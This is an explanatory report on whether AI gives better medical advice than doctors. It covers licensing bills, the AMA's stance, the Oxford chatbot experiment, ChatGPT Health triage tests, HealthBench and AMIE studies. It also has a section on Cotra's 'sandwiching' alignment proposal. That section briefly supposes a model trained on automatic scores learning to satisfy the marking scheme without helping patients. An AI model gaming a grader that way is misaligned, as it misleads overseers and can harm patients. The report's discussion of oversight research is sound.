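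Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. The definition of advisory AI has since become looser. In the Iowa bill, the user was expected to review each suggestion and put it in context before deciding whether to act on it, while in Cicero's August version the user is expected only to "determine how to proceed".

### The American Medical Association's position

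The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker.

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 leaves more room for AI to act on its own. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, AI that takes on clinical functions must earn its authority through evidence. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote quoted by Bihorac defines this as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not to practise medicine. Under this approach, a regulator might authorise a system to judge how urgent chest pain is without recognising the system as a provider. In a later document on liability, the AMA proposed that developers answer for what they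 build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

The AMA's position also protects its members, who would compete with licensed AI. Its arguments therefore deserve close examination, as Cicero's do, but the question of who is responsible for a mistake still needs an answer, whichever group benefits.

The disagreement is most immediate over prescribing. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe certain drugs, and at least one bill in Congress would license AI to do so, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. Utah has already allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew some routine prescriptions in a state pilot. Renewing a long-standing prescription is much easier than choosing a new drug for unexplained chest pain.

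### Five criteria behind the rules

The table applies three of the definitions to the six replies. The FDA column assumes that the developer intends its software to give patients replies like these.

| Reply | New York's definition of medicine | FDA | Cicero's model act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Outside | Not a device | No licence |
| Possible causes | Unclear | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Licence probably needed |
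| Urgency level | Unclear | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | Licence probably needed |
| Named diagnosis | Inside | Device | Licence probably needed |
| Treatment recommendation | Probably inside | Device | Licence probably needed |
| Prescription | Inside | Device, and federal law requires a licensed prescriber | Licence needed |

Much of the disagreement arises because the rules use different criteria. New York's definition depends mainly on content, such as whether someone diagnoses or prescribes. Such content is easy to identify when stated plainly but also easy to disguise. For example, "People with pain like yours usually turn out to have acid reflux" does not formally diagnose anyone, but the person asking will probably take it as a diagnosis.

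Advice can be more or less specific to the individual. A chatbot learns far more about a person from a medical record than from the words "since this morning". Even a general statement can seem personal when it answers a personal question. OpenAI's word "tailored" and the EU court's attention to a patient's own data both rely on how closely advice fits the individual.

Claimed authority depends on how the AI presents itself. It is the easiest criterion to enforce because a false licence number is wrong whatever the medical facts are. But a rule based on it alone would not cover a chatbot that describes itself as software and gives dangerous advice.

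Reliance depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone might read that pain from a heart attack often spreads to the arm, notice that theirs does not, and decide to stay at home. The general fact would then have influenced the decision as much as a diagnosis would have. The wording of a reply is not enough to judge whether a doctor has time to check a recommendation, which the FDA considers, or whether a patient's reliance is reasonable, which is the question under Cicero's bill.

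A professional relationship creates duties such as confidentiality and reasonable care. In US malpractice law, a doctor generally owes these duties to a patient but not to the readers of a newspaper column. Cicero's bill would create such a relationship whenever a licensed service treated a specific person who reasonably relied on it. This rule does not cover services without a licence, so the patient of an exempt adviser would need another basis for a claim.

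### A broad or a narrow definition

The argument for a broad definition is that a reply can cause harm without naming a disease or prescribing a drug. For example, a chatbot might tell someone having a heart attack that the pain can wait until tomorrow, and the delay could be fatal. A definition limited to diagnosis and treatment might miss that reply, and so might a test based on the company's stated purpose, even if the company knew that many people used its chatbot this way. The AMA has proposed that oversight take account of "reasonably expected" uses as well as intended ones, which would close part of this gap.

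Supporters of a narrow definition worry that a broad one would lead companies to make their chatbots refuse health questions or answer them vaguely. Someone who cannot reach a doctor might then lose useful information, including advice to call an ambulance. A broad definition could also cover advice from friends, books and search engines, which nobody expects to need a licence.

In the United States, restrictions on individual advice can also face a constitutional objection, because advice is speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Texas violated a retired veterinarian's right to free speech when it applied its rule requiring a physical examination of the animal to his online advice to pet owners. The case concerned animals and a human adviser, so it does not settle how courts would treat a chatbot, but it shows that states cannot assume they are free to restrict individual advice.

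A broad definition of medical advice is easier to defend if it does not impose the same duties on every reply. The FDA already treats some software as a device without enforcing the rules, and Cicero's bill sets stricter requirements for AI that deals with emergencies. But both sort replies mainly by type and by the seriousness of the condition. "Call an ambulance now" and "this can wait until tomorrow" both give an urgency level for the same chest pain, but the second is far more dangerous if it is wrong. Rules meant to protect patients would have to set a higher standard for telling someone to wait than for telling them to get help.

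## Experiments with people who ask AI about their health

An AI system that diagnoses written cases well may still give the public poor advice. People who ask AI about their health usually have no medical training, so they are less able than doctors to tell which symptoms matter or recognise a wrong answer, yet they have to decide what to type, what to believe and what to do. Testing how well a system serves them requires observing ordinary people as they use it, and few researchers have done so in a randomised experiment.

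### The Oxford experiment

The best-known of these experiments is an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and paid them £2.25 each. Participants read one or two scenarios and imagined having the symptoms.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The conditions included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each scenario contained irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

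Participants chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. The table compares each model working alone, given the full scenario, with the same model in conversation with participants.

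| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

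According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 47% of the control group named a relevant condition, a higher share than in the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

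The gap between the models alone and the people using them is much wider for naming conditions than for choosing a level of care. Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favors longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance, and the models alone got it right only 56% of the time. Even participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice.

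### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pain but didn't say where it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

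Accuracy dropped even more after a model had given a correct answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 35% of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

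GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that participant to go to an emergency department. It told the other to rest in a dark room.

A doctor would also take sudden onset very seriously, so it is reasonable for that detail to change the answer. But a severe headache with a stiff neck can be dangerous even if it starts gradually. GPT-4o gave reassuring advice without a question about how the headache began, which a doctor would have asked.

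Other mistakes came from the models alone. One model recommended Australia's emergency number to a participant in Britain. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simpler methods would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

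The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the results for people. Their results also varied much less, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores on the same scenarios. These differences are a reason for caution about the earlier studies in which software or a trained actor answered an AI's questions, including Google's tests of AMIE with actors.

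### Objections to the Oxford study

OpenAI replied that GPT-4o was an old model it had since withdrawn, and that its newer models were much better at answering health questions. According to The Star, the company said that current ChatGPT models were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Such questions could recover many of the details users leave out, and people seem willing to answer them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants asking about their own health valued a chatbot that first asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

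Better questions might not solve the second problem, that participants often ignored correct suggestions. A newer model might solve it by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with human participants and newer models.

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford research network on AI in medicine, also objected in The Star that the scenarios were invented and that people may behave differently when the illness is their own. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without rereading a page of text, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25. But fear might make them worse at describing symptoms, and they would not have a written summary to copy from. These differences applied to the control group too, so they are a stronger reason to doubt the overall figure of 43% than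 the finding that chatbots did not help.

Records of real use suggest that people also send incomplete messages outside the experiment. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 health conversations from large public sets of chatbot logs. They found messages with missing context and leading questions that can prompt a chatbot to agree with what the user already believes. Users sent a little over two messages per conversation on average, which leaves few chances to correct a misunderstanding.

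### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage two days later. They published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pasted in prepared messages, each ending with a request to choose one of four levels of urgency. No patients or members of the public took part.

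Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with measurements such as blood results and one without. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 answers. For half of them, either of two neighbouring urgency levels was acceptable. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level. Under-triage means advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage means advice that is too urgent.

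| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The widely reported 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged worsening asthma in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in five of 32. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17% (33 of 192). That rate is no more representative of real emergencies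 than 51.6%, since both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

Measurements made ChatGPT Health's advice less cautious. Among patients who could safely stay at home, over-triage fell from 95.3% without measurements to 34.4% with them. But all five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when ChatGPT Health had the patient's test results. Some of those answers named the likely diagnosis but cited other results, such as normal potassium, as reassuring.

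Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. In the scenarios with two acceptable levels, however, a comment that played down the symptoms raised the share of answers with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%.

The researchers also tested whether messages about suicidal thoughts triggered a banner with a crisis line number. In one scenario where the person had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. In two other scenarios with an identified method, it never appeared. This failure is in some ways more worrying than the triage errors, because a crisis banner is a simple safeguard that does not require a fine judgement about urgency.

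### Replies from OpenAI and critics

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The test's messages included instructions for ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided and to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more.

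Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to perform better with real users, because they would supply less complete information. That would follow if ChatGPT Health had to answer at once, but it could recover a missing detail by asking a good question. However, participants in the Oxford experiment could talk to their chatbots for as long as they liked, and doing so did not improve their choices. Neither side has shown how ChatGPT Health performs in a full conversation with a real user.

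A referee whose review was published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper pointed out that the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the advice. The referee also wanted the researchers to let the model answer in its own words.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used the basic version of each of the 60 case descriptions and varied how the message was worded and how the model had to answer. The last column gives the rate for the two emergencies that the 51.6% figure is based on.

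| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original template, with one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The same models therefore appeared to miss 17% or 50% of emergencies depending on the format. In the free-text answers that counted as misses, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal or a symptom returned. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders put this advice in the less urgent category. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the format may also have changed what the models recommended, and their experiment can't separate that effect from the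 effect of the grading scale.

The asthma case is also open to dispute. The full version included raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The version without measurements left this out, but the correct answer was still the emergency department. A physician who reviewed some of the models' answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours was appropriate in that version.

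In a January 2026 test, ChatGPT Health recognised unmistakable emergencies but often advised waiting in a case of worsening asthma. Headlines drew a broader conclusion than the evidence supports, since the test can't show how often the tool fails in emergencies generally. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) also notes that updates may since have changed ChatGPT Health's performance.

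Results for one product do not carry over to others either. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for physicians and gave their conclusion in the title, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*.

### Ratings of chatbot and doctor replies

In another group of studies, people grade written answers, but researchers don't observe what anyone does with them. The most influential is by Ayers and colleagues (2023), who took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer members of the public and gave them to ChatGPT. Health professionals then compared ChatGPT's replies with the doctors' without being told which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of their ratings, and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

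The comparison favoured ChatGPT in several ways. Its replies averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors', and people may mistake length for care. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, so their replies do not represent how they speak to their own patients. The evaluators were not the people who asked the questions, and nobody checked the answers against a confirmed diagnosis. The study shows that a chatbot could write replies that professionals liked, which was surprising in 2023, but it does not show that the chatbot gave safer advice.

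Such ratings can confuse the medical quality of an answer with how trustworthy and clear it seems. A clear, friendly answer can be wrong, and a layperson may have no way to tell. A later study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), separated the two by having five physicians judge the accuracy, urgency and potential harm of AI replies to 30 questions from the same forum, while ten laypeople judged how trustworthy and easy to understand the replies were. The study did not include doctors' replies, so we can't tell from it whether doctors would have done better.

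### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to grade health answers in a more standardised way. It contains 5,000 conversations and was developed with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model writes the reply.

Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each conversation. A criterion is worth up to ten points if it describes something the reply should contain, and as little as minus ten if it describes something harmful. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is:

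score = points earned ÷ total points available from the positive criteria

In a hypothetical rubric for new chest pain, a reply might earn ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance, six for asking about other symptoms, and four for explaining the possible causes. It might lose eight for suggesting that the user wait until tomorrow. A reply that recommends an ambulance and explains the causes, but also says that waiting is fine, would earn 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of 20 possible points, or 30%.

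OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at launch, compared with 32% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the leading models. Physicians given model replies as a starting point improved those from September 2024 models, but not those from April 2025 models. The physicians' results partly reflect the test format, since they do not normally write long chat messages and the rubrics reward replies that cover many points.

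Average scores can also hide serious mistakes. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 46.2% on a harder set of 1,000 conversations, up from 31.6% for o3. Both models have since been superseded, so these scores do not show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

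HealthBench is a better test of advice than an exam, because a reply can earn points for asking a question or admitting uncertainty. But the test ends with that reply, so it doesn't measure whether users answer the question, understand the advice or follow it. The Oxford participants lost most of the benefit at these steps.

### How many people ask, and what they do next

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI's figures in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). This number must refer to ChatGPT as a whole, because Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) appeared two days before ChatGPT Health launched, though some reports, including Mount Sinai's, attribute it to ChatGPT Health. In an earlier survey by the health research group KFF, cited by Bean and colleagues, one in six American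 adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that about 70% of these chats take place outside clinic hours. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day spends about 64% of that time outside a nine-to-five working week, so the figure is only slightly higher than chance would produce. It is therefore weak evidence that people turn to AI because they can't reach a doctor.

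Researchers know much less about what people do after reading the answer. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that studies of self-diagnosis and trust mostly measured what people said they intended to do. In experiments, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. These answers are weak evidence of what people would do, because someone with chest pain at night may have only a chatbot to ask.

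The diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients with real illnesses in China. One participant, a 21-year-old woman with a perforated eardrum, used eight different AI tools and recorded 13 medical visits. The researchers recruited only people who expected to see a doctor several times in the following month, so the study can show how patients combine AI with medical care, but not how many use it instead of seeing a doctor.

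### What no study has measured

No published study appears to have compared the health of people who used a chatbot for advice with that of similar people who did not. The Oxford experiment measured choices about hypothetical illnesses, and the ChatGPT Health test measured answers to prepared messages. Smaller studies have the same gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes one in which experts and laypeople both accepted only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms, but nobody measured whether such answers led to a missed diagnosis or delayed treatment.

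Chatbots could be doing considerable good or harm that these studies do not detect. They might persuade some people to seek help for a heart attack they would have ignored, and reassure others who should have gone to hospital. They might also send many healthy people to clinics that are already full. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA, told Advisory Board (2026) that companies should test such tools in a controlled trial before release to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms.

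A trial testing whether AI advice prevents serious harm from delayed care would have to be large, because such harm is rare. Suppose waiting too long harms one in 1,000 people with a new symptom, and good AI advice would halve that number. Researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also struggle to keep the control group away from chatbots. They could instead invite a random half of the participants to use a particular chatbot, but if the invitation changed the behaviour of only half of those people, the trial would need roughly four times as many participants. More common outcomes, such as unnecessary emergency visits, would be easier to measure, and researchers could count them from medical records instead of asking people what they meant to do.

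## How the definition of medical advice changes the comparison

Whether AI gives better medical advice than doctors depends on how much of a consultation counts as advice. A doctor who sees someone with stomach pain asks questions, presses on the abdomen, works out a likely cause and decides whether the problem can wait. The doctor then chooses a treatment the patient will accept, explains it, and later checks whether it worked. Researchers have compared AI with doctors on most of these tasks, but seldom on all of them at once or with real patients.

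### The parts of a consultation

| Part of the consultation | Have researchers compared AI with doctors? | Kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the history | Yes | Text chats with actors who play patients |
| Examining the patient | Only at reading scans and photographs | Reader studies |
| Diagnosing | Yes, far more than any other part | Reader studies, written cases, actors, a few studies with real patients |
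| Judging urgency | Rarely | Mostly prepared messages, marked against answers that doctors wrote |
| Weighing treatments against the patient's wishes | In part | Written cases, actors and a small clinic study, with doctors rating the plans |
| Explaining | Yes, in writing | Ratings by actors and health professionals |
| Following up | Only in simulation | Actors who return for several text chats |

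One experiment covers several of these rows. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves the advice to a doctor. They defined "individualized medical advice" as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, lifestyle or referral, tailored to one person.

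Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with g-AMIE, with early-career family doctors, and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who do some of the same work as doctors. All three had to interview the patient without giving advice, then write a diagnosis and plan for a senior doctor to review. A language model graded the answers in the last two rows.

| | g-AMIE | Family doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
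|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Correct next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |

The AI's lead over the family doctors was 28 percentage points for diagnosis but less than six for next steps, where everyone did badly. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better than g-AMIE at arranging suitable follow-up. Measuring only diagnosis would have made the AI's advantage look much larger.

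The rules also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because doctors don't normally interview patients by text or withhold their opinion. The family doctors broke the rule against giving advice in 28% of consultations, compared with 10% for g-AMIE. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also avoided the problem of physical examination because the actors could report some findings, whereas a real patient can't reliably report what a doctor would feel when pressing on the abdomen.

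Judging urgency is a separate skill from diagnosis, and *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* treats it separately. In the best-known triage tests of chatbots, doctors wrote the correct answers but did not take the test. The results therefore show how often a chatbot disagreed with a panel of doctors, but not how often an ordinary doctor given the same message would have disagreed with the panel.

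*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison covering treatment and follow-up. In each of 100 scenarios, actors had three text consultations with AMIE and three with one of 21 family doctors, at least a day apart. Specialists judged AMIE's management to be non-inferior to the doctors'. Its treatments and tests were more precise, and its plans followed clinical guidelines more closely.

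The last result is unsurprising because the scenarios came from guidelines and AMIE could search 627 guideline documents. Guidelines can't settle every choice, and Palepu and colleagues point out that two doctors with the same patient and information may decide differently because their circumstances differ. Because actors played the patients and their responses to treatment were scripted, the study can't show whose plan would have worked.

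AMIE did less well on this part of the job with real patients in Boston, where its plans were less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors'. That study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), could not test how well AMIE judges emergencies, because clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care.

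### How the verdict changes with scope

In an invented example, 1,000 people with a new symptom, 20 of whom have an emergency, can consult one of two advisers. The "diagnostician" names the condition correctly 90% of the time but sends only 60% of the emergencies to hospital, so it misses eight. The "cautious adviser" names the condition correctly 70% of the time but sends 95% of the emergencies to hospital, so it misses one.

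The diagnostician is clearly better if medical advice means naming the condition, but if it means telling people what to do, the cautious adviser is better where a mistake is most dangerous. If the diagnostician's 90% accuracy also holds for the emergencies, it names 18 of the 20 conditions correctly. It sends only 12 people to hospital, so at least six get the right diagnosis and the wrong advice.

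The verdict can change again if the comparison includes the other 980 people. Suppose the diagnostician sends 5% of them to hospital unnecessarily and the cautious adviser sends 30%. The cautious adviser then catches seven more emergencies but causes 245 more unnecessary trips, or 35 for each extra emergency caught. That may be worthwhile if delay would be fatal, but less so if the hospital is already full.

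The comparison also depends on whether people follow the advice. If everyone trusts the diagnostician, but only 60% of people go to hospital when the cautious adviser tells them to, the cautious adviser's advantage disappears.

| What counts | Diagnostician | Cautious adviser | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the condition | 900 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | Diagnostician |
| Sending emergencies to hospital | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Cautious adviser |
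| Sparing other people an unnecessary trip | 931 of 980 | 686 of 980 | Diagnostician |
| Emergencies that reach hospital | 12 of 20 | about 11 of 20 | Diagnostician, narrowly |

Either adviser could be the AI or the doctor. Real systems can also have this kind of uneven skill. Working alone, the models that Bean and colleagues tested in the Oxford experiment were much better at naming conditions than at choosing the right level of care.

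### Compared with whom

What the AI is compared with matters just as much. In the invented example, suppose a specialist would send all 20 emergencies to hospital and an average family doctor would send 17. Ten people would go if they had only a search engine, and eight would go if they had no help. The diagnostician, which sends 12, is worse than either doctor but better than a search engine or no help. The cautious adviser, which sends 19, is worse only than the specialist.

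If only half of the 20 people can reach a family doctor in time and the rest have no help, about 12 or 13 will go to hospital (half of 17 plus half of eight). About the same number would go if all 20 used the diagnostician and followed its advice. So an AI that is worse than a doctor could still be as useful as a doctor whom many patients can't reach.

The same kind of AI can look better or worse depending on what a study compares it with. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* describes two studies of treatment guidance. In both, language models did better than search engines but worse than clinical guidelines.

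In the Oxford experiment, people with a chatbot did no better than people who used their normal sources, mostly search engines and health websites. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, however, cites evidence that language models answer about 80% of yes-or-no health questions correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines. The results most likely differ because these figures measure the answers a tool supplies, while the experiment measured what people do with them. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine needs evidence about what people do with the answers.

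For some users, the realistic alternative to asking AI is asking nobody. A survey cited in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that people without regular access to primary care are especially likely to ask AI for medical advice, but few of them have nowhere else to go. Gallup describes a group of Americans without a personal doctor who rely mainly on walk-in clinics, emergency rooms, medical websites and health professionals they know. For them, the question is whether AI leads to better decisions than those sources do, including decisions about when to use them.

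### Health advice as a test for AI alignment

AI safety researchers had a similar debate about whom to compare AI with before chatbots became popular. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could probably give better health advice than people on Reddit or Facebook. This was an intuition about how much GPT-3 had absorbed from its training text, and Cotra did not test it. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they could potentially outperform some group of people at a particular task.

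In the replies, the label depended heavily on whom the model was compared with. One reader proposed the average family doctor, since most people would ask one, rather than a layperson or the best doctor in the field. Another thought GPT-3 might be superhuman even relative to doctors, given the breadth of its knowledge. In response to a related objection, Cotra said that a model could be better than one group at a task and worse than another, and gave doctors as an example of people who would still give better medical advice.

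The family doctor is a sensible default comparison for someone who can see one. AI could help people who can't, even if it performs worse than a family doctor would. If a family doctor would refer the patient to a specialist, AI should be compared with the specialist.

Cotra was mainly interested in alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a medical question as an ill-informed internet user would, even if it had the information for a better answer. The problem was how to get the better answer, and how people could recognize it when they had less medical information than the model.

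Health advice suited this purpose because it had no simple automatic score. A program can learn the board game Go by playing millions of games, because the rules determine who won each one. But someone has to judge whether "see a doctor this week" was good advice, and a layperson may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident and friendly.

"Sandwiching" is Cotra's proposed way to study this problem. The model sits between two groups, one that knows less than it does and one that knows more. For health advice, these could be laypeople and doctors. The experiment has three steps:

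1. Doctors train one copy of the model by writing and rating answers. This shows how good its advice can become.
2. Laypeople train another copy without any help from doctors. They can use other tools, such as a model that explains medical terms, or divide a hard question into easier ones.
3. Doctors mark the answers from both copies.

Suppose the doctors approve 85% of the answers from the copy they trained, and 60% of the answers from a copy that laypeople trained without special tools. If better tools raise the laypeople's result to 80%, the tools have closed four-fifths of the gap ((80 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.8). A method that works here might also work later, when a model knows more than any person and no expert can check its answers.

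One reader objected that medicine might be too easy a test, because developers could train a model on advice written by doctors. Cotra answered that imitation would not let the model do better than the people it imitated. Another reader thought that experts largely agree on what good medical advice is, unlike good moral advice. This is truer of diagnosis than of treatment. Palepu and colleagues note that doctors can reasonably disagree about how to treat the same patient.

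Since 2021, health advice has gained automatic scores of a kind, such as those from HealthBench. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes medical AI trained in simulated clinics, where a version of Google's Gemini marks the AI's consultations on 60 measures, including how well it remembers earlier visits. These scores make training and testing much faster, but they measure agreement with a marking scheme, and a system could learn to satisfy the scheme without helping patients more.

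Recent models do better than many doctors at diagnosing written cases, so researchers can no longer assume that a doctor's opinion is the better one. They can check a model's diagnosis against the confirmed diagnosis instead, but to judge its advice they would need to know what happened to the patients.

### Inferring good advice from good diagnosis

If AI diagnoses better than doctors, that is some evidence that it also gives better advice, because a wrong diagnosis usually leads to wrong advice. Sometimes the right diagnosis settles what to do. Nearly everyone having a heart attack, for example, needs to go to hospital at once. Diagnostic skill is much weaker evidence of good advice for a man with early prostate cancer. He may be able to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, and the best choice depends partly on which side effects he is willing to risk.

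Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors made a stronger argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. In an extract published as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five "cognitive medical tasks":

- collecting relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
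- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They conclude that AI alone is likely to provide better care on these tasks than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. They also argue that doctors who try to correct a superior AI will tend to make its results worse. Experiments on written cases give this some support, since doctors with AI seldom scored higher than the AI alone. Khosla is a venture capitalist with investments in AI, but that does not make the argument wrong.

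The five tasks cover much more than diagnosis, but they leave out physical examination, and treatment that follows guidelines does not always suit the patient. The medical reference service epocrates notes that physical procedures will keep clinicians involved in any case. In its view, the near-term questions are which thinking tasks to separate from the rest and who will be responsible for them.

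Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors carry out recommended steps, but raising scores on those measures does not necessarily improve care, as the physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites a recent randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI tool improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

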